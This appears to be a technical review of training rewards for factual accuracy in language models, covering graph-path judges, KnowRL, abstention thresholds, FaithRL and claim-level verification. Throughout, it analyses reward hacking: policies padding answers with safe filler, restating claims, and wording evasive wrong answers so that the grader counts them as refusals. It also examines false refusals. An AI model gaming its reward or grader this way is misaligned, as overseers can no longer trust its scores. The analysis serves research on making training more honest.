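Path training raised Qwen3's MedQA score by 12.8 percentage points, more than SFT on MedQA did, which is the best evidence that path training can transfer. Gemma also improved, but SFT on MedQA helped it more. Qwen2.5 answered only three more questions correctly. That result comes from a different version of the model, made by averaging the weights of two path-trained models, so there is no MedQA result for the judge that scored 85.0.

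All these tests measure whether a judge can also diagnose patients. A reward model doesn't need that ability, because it scores another model's reasoning. Khatwani and colleagues did not use their judges to train another model, so their results don't show how well the judges would work as rewards.

### Two names for high potassium

Some of the low scores come from comparing words instead of meanings. In one example, the model had to predict the last entity on a path that starts at "Elevated k" and passes through a group of terms about chronic kidney disease. Its answer was "Hyperkalemia", the medical name for high potassium. The reference answer was "K excess" (K is the symbol for potassium). The two names mean the same thing but share no words, so the model's answer scored zero.

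Relations cause the same problem. When asked to complete a path, the model wrote "subset_includes_item" where the graph had "has_member", which means much the same. A reward based on exact matches would discourage such correct answers. Comparing concept identifiers instead of names would help when two names share an identifier, but relations would need their own list of equivalents.

Synonyms can't explain much of the variation when the model chooses from ten paths, because it can copy the names it is given. They may explain part of the drop in diagnosis scores, since ROUGE-L penalises even a correct diagnosis if its wording differs from the doctor's.

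The potassium example also shows that a positive path may explain little. "Elevated k" and "K excess" describe nearly the same condition, and the path connects them only because both belong to the same group of terms. A judge that learns to prefer such paths learns which names the graph connects rather than why a patient is ill.

### Was a curriculum missing?

Kansal and Jha attribute the poor transfer to the lack of a "compositional training curriculum", meaning training that first teaches simple facts and then how to combine them. They say their own method overcomes the problem.

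Their experiments don't test this explanation, because they never compare a curriculum with the same examples in another order. They also don't train a judge or test on MedQA or the hospital notes. A direct test would be to train two judges on the same paths, one starting with single hops and the other in random order, and compare their diagnoses. Khatwani and colleagues list curriculum learning as something to try.

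### An earlier gap between graph scores and answers

A similar gap appeared in an earlier system, *OCEAN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used a graph to evaluate reasoning offline, meaning from recorded examples, without querying the graph during training. (This team is not the one that trained a model on marked errors.) They turned paths from Wikidata5M, a general knowledge graph, into about 6,000 questions with written reasoning. A small model, GPT-2 Medium, learned from these which words to expect in reasoning that follows the graph.

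The method then estimates the value of a recorded chain of reasoning by averaging a score over its words:

word score = (probability under the policy / reference probability) × log(probability under the starting model)

The reference probability comes from the small graph model for words that name entities and from the starting model for other words. Suppose the policy and the starting model both give an entity a probability of 0.2. The score is −0.8 if the graph model gives that entity a probability of 0.4, and −6.4 if it gives 0.05. Training raises the estimated value, so it most strongly discourages entities to which the graph model assigns a low probability.

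The calculation does not measure whether a statement is true. In addition, every word score is zero or negative, so with a limited set of examples the policy can raise the estimate just by making the recorded words less probable.

Wu and colleagues trained four models this way and tested them on three sets of multi-hop questions. The estimated value rose for every model on every set. But accuracy, measured with and without supporting text, rose in ten of 20 comparisons and fell in the other ten. For Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, the estimated value rose from −19.1 to −3.1, while accuracy without supporting text fell from 28.1% to 27.5%. Results were a little better on three sets of science and medical questions, where accuracy rose in 15 of 20 comparisons and the average change across all 20 was a gain of 0.7 points. The method harmed accuracy much less than SFT on answers, which cut Llama 3's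 accuracy on HotpotQA with supporting text from 32.8% to 8.2%.

### When later steps hide an early error

A judge that scores each step must also combine the scores. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCPRM*, point out that adding or averaging them lets later correct steps offset an early wrong one, which they call risk compensation. Their remedy is to multiply the probabilities that each step is safe, so that one bad step lowers the score of everything after it. They add the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks paths in the same order:

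reward = sum of log(safety of each step) + log(match with the question)

The second term is there because multiplication penalises long paths. It estimates how well the entity types on the path fit the question. For example, a question about the microRNAs involved in breast cancer might call for a path from a disease to a gene to a microRNA.

The table compares three invented paths. The last column is the product of the safety probabilities multiplied by the match.

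| Path | Safety of each step | Average | Product | Match | Product × match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 0.8 each | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Early error, then three strong steps | 0.3, then 0.98 each | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Six sound steps | 0.8 each | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

Averaging ranks the flawed path first. Multiplication ranks it below the sound four-step path but still above the sound six-step path. The match term corrects this only because the flawed path fits the question less well than the other two.

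Chen and colleagues tested how often a judge ranks a valid path above an invalid one. With Llama 3.1 8B, their judge ranked 95.3% of medical pairs correctly, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary step-by-step judge. The figures were 88.1% and 86.7% on Chinese criminal law, and 81.9% and 80.2% on CWQ. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since an existing judge that does so without the match term scored below the ordinary judge in eight of nine comparisons, though often only slightly.

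The judge guides a search rather than training the model that answers. The search repeatedly extends promising paths through the graph and returns the entities at the ends of the best ones. One of its top three answers was correct for 85.0% of medical questions and 82.3% of legal ones, and its top answer was correct for 73.3% of CWQ questions. These results are 2.0, 1.1 and 0.5 points higher than those of the best search guided by GPT-4o-mini. The standard deviations of the new system's results are 1.9 to 3.3 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

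### Paired judges for graphs and text

Written reasoning can be wrong even when the graph path it is based on is sound. Wang, Song and colleagues therefore trained one judge for graph paths and another for text in *DPRM*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They trained each judge on pairs of right and wrong chains, using the DPO formula. The wrong graph paths contain a false entity, a false relation or a break between triples. The wrong texts contain errors, skip steps or add irrelevant ones.

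No one has to label individual steps, because the formula gives each step a score:

step score = 0.05 × log(probability under the judge / probability under its starting model)

A step scores 0.07 if training has raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and −0.08 if training has lowered it from 0.1 to 0.02. The researchers also convert graph paths into text and text into graph paths, so each judge learns from both kinds of data.

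When answering a question, a language model proposes eight triples and the graph judge picks one. The model then writes eight versions of the next reasoning step, and the text judge picks one. This continues for up to four rounds after the first step. Each choice depends only on the current step, so later steps can't offset an early error in the scores. But the system also can't undo a bad choice.

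On CWQ, the system's output contained a correct answer for 73.0% of questions, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues report this as a 16.6% improvement, relative to the earlier score. F1, which also penalises wrong answers, was 59.9%, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method on that measure. The system therefore seems to include a correct answer more often without making its full list of answers much more accurate. On WebQSP, the share of questions with a correct answer rose by 0.6 points and F1 by 1.0. When the judges did not exchange data, the share of CWQ questions with a correct answer fell to 68.2%.

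### A judge used as a training reward

DPRM and SCPRM use their judges only to select paths and steps at answer time. Gao and colleagues used theirs as a GRPO reward, so their experiment tests more directly what a judge adds to training. Their judge learns from questions and correct answers, without labelled paths. It groups all paths that reach the same answer, so it can credit some more than others, and it penalises each path for the wrong entities it also reaches.

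A Llama model first learns to imitate the paths that the judge prefers, then generates its own. The reward for a path is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, if the path reaches a correct answer, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o answers the question from the entities that the paths reach. The table shows the F1 of these answers.

| Training of the path generator | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred paths only | 80.8 | 61.5 |
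| Then GRPO, 1 for reaching a correct answer | 80.6 | 61.0 |
| Then GRPO, judge's score for reaching a correct answer | 81.9 | 62.8 |

GRPO helped only when the reward included the judge's score, and the gains were 1.1 and 1.3 points. The judge mattered more in the imitation stage. F1 fell to 77.8 on WebQSP and 59.5 on CWQ when imitation gave equal weight to every path that reaches an answer, instead of using the judge's preferences, and GRPO used the simple reward. A judge can therefore provide a useful reward for finding evidence in a graph, at least when the graph contains the answer. The trained model only writes search paths, so the experiment doesn't test whether such a reward makes a model's own statements more accurate.

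## Checking each reasoning step against a knowledge base

In KnowRL, Ren and colleagues use a language model to check each factual statement in the reasoning against encyclopedia articles. The share of supported statements becomes part of the reward. The method doesn't use graph paths, so it doesn't need a judge that learns which path fits a question. On a test of hard factual questions, training with this reward cut one 7B model's wrong answers by about a quarter. The number of correct answers stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from the model declining to answer more often.

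### How KnowRL computes the reward

The policy writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer. A language model splits the reasoning into atomic facts, software retrieves entries from a knowledge base, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marks each fact as supported or not. GPT-4o-mini also grades the answer. The reward adds three scores:

reward = format score + answer score + supported facts / all facts

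The format score rewards laying out the response as instructed. The answer score is 2 for a right answer, 1 for refusing to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Format aside, a wrong answer therefore earns between −1 and 0 in total, a refusal between 1 and 2, and a right answer between 2 and 3. This means well-supported reasoning can't lift a wrong answer above a right one, which was possible with Kansal and Jha's word count.

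ZJUNLP, the research group behind KnowRL, released *KnowRL-Knowledge-Base*, in which each entry is a Wikipedia title and the article's full text rather than a triple. The group extracted the main entities from each training question, searched a November 2023 snapshot of English Wikipedia for titles that match or contain an entity's name, and kept up to three articles per entity. The snapshot has 6.4 million entries, but the database takes up only 189 megabytes. That would be about 30 bytes per article if it held them all, so it can contain only a small part of Wikipedia.

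Software can check a statement against a knowledge graph by looking up the triple and comparing the relation and its direction. KnowRL uses articles instead, so it needs a language model to judge whether the text supports a statement. This makes the check more flexible, because articles can support facts that nobody has turned into triples, and a good model can match different terms for the same thing, such as hyperkalemia and high potassium. But the check depends on the model's judgement. Articles also don't contain a path from the question to the answer, so KnowRL can check whether a statement is supported, but not whether it helps to answer the question.

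### A right answer from invented steps

Suppose the question is "Which country did the architect of the Sydney Opera House come from?" The architect was Jørn Utzon, a Dane. The table shows four possible responses, all in the correct format. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages if the policy sampled all four in one group.

| Reasoning | Answer | Facts supported | Reward | Advantage, answer score only | Advantage, full reward |
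|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utzon designed it. Utzon won the competition in 1957. Utzon was born in Copenhagen. Copenhagen is in Denmark. | Denmark | 4 of 4 | 3.0 | +0.82 | +0.99 |
| Arne Jacobsen designed it. Jacobsen won the competition in 1957. Jacobsen was born in Copenhagen. Copenhagen is in Denmark. | Denmark | 2 of 4 | 2.5 | +0.82 | +0.55 |
| It is in Sydney. It opened in 1973. | "I don't know" | 2 of 2 | 2.0 | 0 | +0.11 |
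| It is in Sydney. Sydney is in Australia. | Australia | 2 of 2 | 0 | −1.63 | −1.65 |

Jacobsen was a real Danish architect, but he didn't design the Opera House. With the answer score alone, training reinforces the invented story as strongly as the true one. The fact score lowers the invented story's advantage from 0.82 to 0.55, which is still positive, so training still makes the claim about Jacobsen more likely, but by a smaller amount. If the other three responses had all given the true story, the invented one would have an advantage of −1.73. The fact score therefore corrects false reasoning best on questions that the policy already reasons about well.

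The way ZJUNLP chose the articles can also leave gaps in the database. This question names only the Opera House, so the database would include articles about Utzon and Jacobsen only if other training questions mentioned them. Without those articles, both true birthplaces could count as unsupported, and the rewards for the Danish answers would fall to 2.75 and 2.25. Such gaps are likely in the middle steps of a chain, where the reasoning introduces entities that the question doesn't name. Matching names against titles can bring in the wrong articles too. "Mercury" could match the planet, the metal and several people, and only three articles fit.

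### When it pays to answer

Suppose a right answer earns a, declining earns b and a wrong answer earns −c. If the policy has a chance p of being right, then answering earns on average

p × a − (1 − p) × c

This is more than b when

p > (b + c) / (a + c)

With KnowRL's values, the break-even chance is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 2/3. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace this comparison to a rule that Chow published in 1970. The table applies it to four sets of scores.

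| Right | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

*TIAR* (2026) derives the threshold of one half for the scores 1, 0 and −1, which a system called TruthRL uses. When Ren and colleagues tried the scores in the last row, which treat a refusal as a wrong answer, the model learned to guess. The formula predicts this, because a wrong guess then scores no lower than a refusal.

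The threshold of 2/3 assumes that the fact score is the same whether the policy answers or declines. In general, answering pays when

p > (2 + supported share when declining − supported share when answering) / 3

If the policy declines after stating only safe facts, its supported share is 1. If half the reasoning behind a guess is invented, the share is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.83. The fact score can therefore encourage refusals even though it has no term for them.

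GRPO can also move the threshold, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a group of two contains one refusal and one answer, only the order of the rewards matters, as in Kansal and Jha's training, so training favors answering when the probability of being correct is above 1/2 rather than 2/3. This effect disappears in very large groups. Bottman and Oblomkov leave out the division in their experiments for a similar reason.

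Their experiments test the rule directly. In one setting, they trained a 1.5B Qwen model on school mathematics problems and gave it a fixed reward for "I don't know". The model initially got 70.1% of its answers right, so it should keep answering as long as the reward for "I don't know" is less than 70.1% of the reward for a right answer. Across this and six other settings with proofs and computer code, no run that started above the break-even success rate ended with the model giving up on attempts, but most that started well below it did. A model that started slightly below it could keep making attempts if its success rate rose fast enough during training. That is less likely with factual recall, because practice doesn't teach a model facts it is missing, such as a date.

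*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this kind of reward encourages the model to decline to give answers that are unlikely to be correct, but doesn't ensure that it can identify them.

### Five correct answers before and after

Ren and colleagues tested KnowRL on 300 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short, deliberately difficult factual questions. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's much larger R1. The table shows the percentages as numbers of questions.

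| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Precision on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before KnowRL | 5 (1.7%) | 234 (78.0%) | 61 (20.3%) | 2.1% |
| After KnowRL | 5 (1.7%) | 173 (57.7%) | 122 (40.7%) | 2.8% |

The model declined 61 more questions and got 61 fewer wrong. In their abstract, Ren and colleagues call this a 20.3% reduction in the incorrect rate, but the drop is 20.3 percentage points, or 26% of the original errors.

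These figures can't show whether the model learned which questions to decline. If it had replaced 61 of its 239 earlier answers at random with "I don't know", it would have had a 23% chance of keeping all five correct answers. When a model knows almost none of the answers, nearly any refusal removes an error, even one chosen at random. A fair test of the model's judgement needs questions that it can answer about half the time.

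The trained model also remained far from maximising its own reward. With only the answer score, its average on these questions rose from −0.54 to −0.14, while declining every question would have scored 1. Its precision was 2.8%, against a break-even point of 67%, so it should have declined nearly every question, yet it still answered 59% of them. One reason may be that the training questions were easier. Another is that the answer score does not push the policy towards declining a question when every sampled response is a wrong answer rather than "I don't know".

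Skywork-OR1-7B is a relative of the DeepSeek model with further reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. SFT raised its correct answers on SimpleQA from about 2% to 10% of questions, but left its incorrect answers at 77%. The model declined the remaining 13% or so, and about 11% of the answers it gave were right.

Which result is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The fine-tuned Skywork model gave six times as many correct answers as the KnowRL-trained DeepSeek model and had higher precision, but it also gave about 58 more wrong answers. The Skywork model does worse on KnowRL's answer score, at −0.44 against −0.14, but much better when answers are scored only as correct or not. Neither model would be useful for answering questions like these without looking things up.

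### Is declining the aim?

Ren and colleagues see the refusals as a goal of training. They attribute hallucination to models' inability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and they want models to learn to say "I don't know" instead of making something up.

That is a reasonable aim for this model. Reinforcement learning mostly works with answers the policy can already produce, and the DeepSeek model could rarely produce the right ones. The fact score can mark a statement as unsupported, but the reward contains no correct statement for the model to learn. A user is usually better off with no answer than with a false one. Ordinary tests don't show this benefit because they reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

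Ren and colleagues did not measure false refusals, where the model declines a question it could have answered correctly. One way to measure them is to ask the same questions again and tell the model it must answer. Moon (2026) used this method in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* to compare models' decisions about whether to answer with their forced answers.

Moon's results show that a higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean better self-knowledge. The experiment covered 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt stated the break-even chance, and some also told the model to reply with an answer or with "I abstain". With a break-even chance of 75%, this instruction raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. But when the prompt kept the instruction and the break-even chance rose from 50% to 90%, refusals fell by 0.8 percentage points, although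 they should have risen. The instruction made the models refuse more often without teaching them when to refuse. Even when the prompt gave them the probability that an answer was correct, they barely considered the break-even chance.

These results show that a doubled refusal rate could come from a general readiness to decline. But these models were responding to instructions, while KnowRL changes the policy through training, so the results don't show that KnowRL taught its model to refuse indiscriminately.

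The same doubt applies to transfer, because a general habit of declining to answer would also carry over to new tasks. Ren and colleagues also used ChineseSimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese, although the knowledge base is in English. They report that the method carries over to tasks unlike its training data, and conclude that the model learned a general habit of verification. To tell whether it learned to verify or to decline, we would need to see correct answers hold up on questions that the model has a real chance of answering.

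Training for refusals could also have made the model worse at problems it can solve by reasoning. Ren and colleagues tested this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and report that performance remained strong on both. AIME is a coarse measure because it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### Scoring sentences instead of whole responses

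KnowRL checks facts one at a time but adds the results into a single reward, so the claim about Jacobsen could still be rewarded for the correct final answer. Two related systems attach the result of each check to the sentence it concerns.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give a sentence 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The total reward is the average of these scores plus 1 for a right answer. GRPO turns the total into an advantage, and training then adjusts the advantage for each sentence:

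- A supported sentence always gets a positive advantage.
- A contradicted sentence always gets a negative one.
- Any other sentence keeps the advantage of the whole response.

The four responses about the Opera House have totals of 2, 1, 1 and 1 if the evidence covers every fact. The response about Jacobsen has an advantage of −0.58. Its false sentences keep that value, and its true ones get +0.58. Training therefore makes the false claim less likely, unlike in KnowRL. But the true but useless sentences in the reasoning for the answer "Australia" also get +0.58. "I don't know" gets no reward beyond that for its supported facts, so the break-even chance is zero under this answer score.

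Li and Ng trained a 7B Qwen base model on 2,000 questions with evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval-QA, where a model picks the correct one of two answers, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Some of the HaluEval-QA gain may come from learning to do the task at all, since the base model scored no better than chance. Adjusting the training signal for each sentence worked better than using the answer reward alone or adding the average fact score to it. The latter is the closest to KnowRL's design.

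*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach right answers through bad reasoning. Small models answered questions about news articles, and a larger model compared each sentence of their reasoning with the article. DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model gave a supported answer to 67.4% of the questions, but only 6.0% of its chains of reasoning had no unsupported sentences. Many of the unsupported sentences were asides, and 39.1% of the chains had none among the sentences most relevant to the answer.

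False reasoning steps can matter later even when the answer is correct. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such steps, and the 1.5B model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of them. They kept the most difficult of five candidate questions each time, so this rate is close to a worst case. In support of Ren and colleagues' main argument, they also found that training the model with GRPO on answers alone made its answers more faithful to the article but its reasoning less so.

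FaithRL gives every word of the reasoning −1 if the answer is wrong, so it penalises even true statements that lead to the wrong answer "Australia". If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets 1 and each unsupported one gets −1. FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the policy write a new continuation. The original and new versions are identical up to the cut, so comparing their rewards isolates the effect of what came after it.

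The table shows averages over five question sets for the 1.5B model. F1 measures how closely the answers match the correct ones.

| Training | Answers supported by the text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO on answers only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL without new continuations | 67.2% | 54.3 |
| FaithRL without the redundancy penalty | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

Scoring the sentences without adding the new continuations made answers more accurate but hardly more faithful. The checks seem to help most when the policy is also given a better continuation.

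Nie and colleagues use the redundancy penalty to counter reward hacking, after finding that the model added correct sentences that contributed nothing new. The penalty subtracts 0.2 each time a supported sentence closely repeats an earlier one. KnowRL's fact score could be exploited in a similar way, since adding two true but irrelevant facts to the story about Jacobsen would raise its reward from 2.50 to 2.67. The redundancy penalty wouldn't apply to new but irrelevant facts like these, because it covers only near-repetitions.

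Both systems supply the evidence for each training question, but FaithRL's models also receive the text during the test. FaithRL's results therefore measure faithfulness to a document, while KnowRL's SimpleQA results measure recall from memory.

### One model as checker and grader

KnowRL uses GPT-4o-mini to check both whether the facts are supported and whether the answer is right, so a weakness in its judgement can affect both parts of the reward. For example, if GPT-4o-mini tends to accept confident wording, an invented story may score higher on both its facts and its answer.

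Errors in grading the answer affect the reward more than errors in checking facts. Grading a wrong answer as right adds 3 points, while wrongly accepting one of four facts adds 0.25. Grading an evasive wrong answer as a refusal adds 2 points, so a policy could raise its reward without becoming more honest by finding wording that GPT-4o-mini counts as a refusal.

Ren and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. This guards against quirks of GPT-4o-mini, but not against errors that language models share. Shi and colleagues' comparison of people and models also pointed to this risk.

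Li and Ng use a simple program to compare the answer with the correct one, and a separate small model, trained to detect unsupported text, to check the sentences. A mistake by one then doesn't carry over to the other. The program grades answers more crudely, however, because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In Moon's test on 240 replies with carefully checked labels, a language model graded 97.1% correctly and a text-matching program 83.8%. That favours a language model for grading short answers, but the replies came from models that had not trained against this grader. During training, the policy can be rewarded for answers that exploit the grader's mistakes.

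Using a separate judge for the final test can reveal whether a model has merely learned to satisfy the checker used in training. Nie and colleagues trained with the same small checking model as Li and Ng but measured the results with Qwen3-32B. By that measure, the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind the 1.5B model's correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, so the improvement was not limited to the training checker's own scores.

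## Checking long answers claim by claim

In KnowRL, most of the reward comes from comparing a short final answer with an answer key. A question such as "Who was Marie Curie?" has no answer key, because two good replies can have almost no facts in common. Developers instead use a verifier to check the claims in the reply and count how many it accepts. A model can raise the share of accepted claims without any gain in knowledge, by saying less or by moving to a subject where true statements are easy to make. The rewards for long answers differ mainly in how they discourage this.

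### Dozens of verdicts for one answer

Most systems build on one of three checking methods. FActScore splits an answer into atomic claims and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE uses Google instead, rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own, and drops those it classifies as irrelevant. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, and it uses the surrounding sentences as context, so the claims don't need rewriting. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), VeriScore was developed partly because SAFE's relevance check also discards many claims worth checking.

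All three are slow. Li and colleagues, who developed KLCF (knowledge-level consistency reinforcement learning framework), timed two of them on 50 answers. FActScore averaged 52 searches and 198 seconds per answer, and VeriScore averaged 33 searches and 235 seconds. Each step of KLCF training uses 512 answers, so checking them one after another with VeriScore would take about 33 hours. Earlier projects such as FLAME avoided this delay by scoring a fixed collection of answers in advance and training with DPO.

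### A reward with three terms

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) made the check fast enough to use during GRPO. The paper first appeared in 2025, so other papers from that year include comparisons with it. The team wanted to correct the lower factual accuracy of reasoning models. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, 44.7% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1 passed VeriScore's check, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out its reasoning first.

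Their reward adds three terms:

reward = accepted / (all + 1) + λ × log(1 + accepted) + μ × better

Here "accepted" is the number of claims that VeriScore marks as supported, and "all" is the total number of claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, "better" is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

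The 1 in the first denominator avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also rewards the policy for making more true claims. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98, while a plain percentage would give all three full marks.

Suppose the policy considers adding a claim that has a chance p of being accepted. The first term rises on average if

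p > accepted / (all + 1)

A new claim helps only if its probability of passing is higher than the answer's current score. If the score is 0.80, the policy gains by adding a trivial claim that is 95% likely to pass and loses by adding an important one that is 70% likely to pass. This formula therefore discourages very short answers but encourages safe filler.

The relevance term is meant to stop the filler. In an early experiment, Xilun Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed, but little of it was about Wildes.

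The team sped up VeriScore by sending all of an answer's sentences to the claim extractor at once, running the searches in parallel, and then verifying all the claims together. Checking an answer took less than 5 seconds with copies of Llama 3.3 70B running on 32 GPUs, compared with 2 minutes for the original software.

### Results on six test sets

Xilun Chen's team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 questions written by Llama 4. They used 3,000 for SFT, training on the most accurate of ten answers to each question. They used the other 4,000 for GRPO, with four answers per question. The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward had no detail term.

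The table compares this model with the original Llama. Precision here means the share of claims that VeriScore accepts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

| Test set | Questions | Precision | Accepted claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Specific objects and concepts | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | Requests for information | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
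| AlpacaFact | Factual requests from real users | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | People with Wikipedia pages | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | Difficult questions checked by people | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | Difficult requests from real chats | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

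The average number of rejected claims fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8, while the number of accepted claims rose. On LongFact and FAVA, almost all of the improvement came from making fewer rejected claims. On Factory-Hard, the number of accepted claims more than doubled. The model may have recalled more of what it knew, but it may also have moved to safer, more general statements. Factory-Hard is the only set where GPT-4o preferred the original model, which gives some support to the second explanation.

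DPO on similar data reached almost the same average precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. GRPO's advantage was therefore in answer quality. This advantage may come more from the relevance term than from learning from fresh answers, since the DPO pairs depended only on precision and length.

The final tests used the original VeriScore with different extraction and verification models from those used in training, which guards against quirks of the training models. The tests and the training reward still share VeriScore's general approach, and no people checked the answers. Xilun Chen's team cites an estimate of $4 per answer for a human check.

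### Rewarding factuality alone

Removing the other two terms shows which kind of reward hacking this formula encourages. The figures are averages over the six test sets.

| Reward | Precision | Accepted claims | Rejected claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Factuality only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
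| Factuality and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Xilun Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding factuality alone leads to much shorter answers. Here, however, the number of accepted claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, possibly because of the 1 in the denominator. The problem was relevance, since GPT-4o picked these answers in only 43.5% of comparisons.

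Adding the detail term gave the highest precision in the table and the least popular answers. The team found that these answers contained many general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A developer who measured only precision and the number of accepted claims would have chosen this model. The relevance term largely fixed the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

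If a reward penalises the share of claims that are false, a model can also reduce the penalty by restating a true claim in several ways. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, addresses this by grouping claims that mean the same thing and checking one from each group. The size of its factuality penalty also depends on how well the answer does the medical task.

### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward, called binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR). An answer earns 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

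Before training, the team searched Google with a reference answer to each question and saved up to ten pages. During training, software picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compared the whole answer with them in a single pass. In the same amount of time, this method handled two to four times as many answers as the team's version of VeriScore.

The verifier checks only for contradictions, so it doesn't penalize a claim, true or invented, that the saved pages don't cover. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported.

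To see how the two rewards differ, suppose a model gives three answers to "Who was Marie Curie?":

- The **detailed** answer makes ten claims about her life and gets the year of her physics prize wrong.
- The **brief** answer says only that she was a physicist born in Warsaw.
- The **off-topic** answer says that she was a physicist and adds nine true facts about the Nobel Prize.

The table assumes that neither verifier makes mistakes, that the documents include the year of the prize, and that the relevance judge rates only the detailed answer above the untrained model's answer.

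| Answer | Claims accepted | Graded, factuality only | Graded, with relevance (μ = 0.1) | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 9 of 10 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Brief | 2 of 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Off-topic | 10 of 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1 |

The graded reward ranks the detailed answer first only with the relevance bonus, and then by just 0.01. The binary reward ranks it last, although it is the most useful of the three answers.

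Longer answers earn the binary reward less often, even if each claim is just as reliable. If every claim has a 95% chance of being free of contradictions, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. Adding a claim can never raise the reward, and attempting a difficult question can never earn more than saying "I don't know", because that always earns 1.

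Training avoids short, uninformative answers only because it penalises drift from the starting model, which usually gives full answers. In one experiment by Tong Chen's team, a penalty weight of 0.001 was too low to prevent short, uninformative answers, but 0.003 was enough.

One advantage of the binary reward is that, once an answer contains no contradictions, making it vaguer or adding safe filler doesn't raise the reward further. Those changes can still raise a graded reward a little.

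### Effects on other skills

Tong Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each kind of reward and tested it on factual accuracy and ten measures of other abilities. Among these measures, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge general answers, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

| | Untrained | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
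| False claims on WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 83.5 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| Average of all ten measures | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The graded reward lowered the quality of general answers but barely changed performance in mathematics and programming. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average fell from 58.7 to 57.5 under the graded reward and to 58.2 under the binary one.

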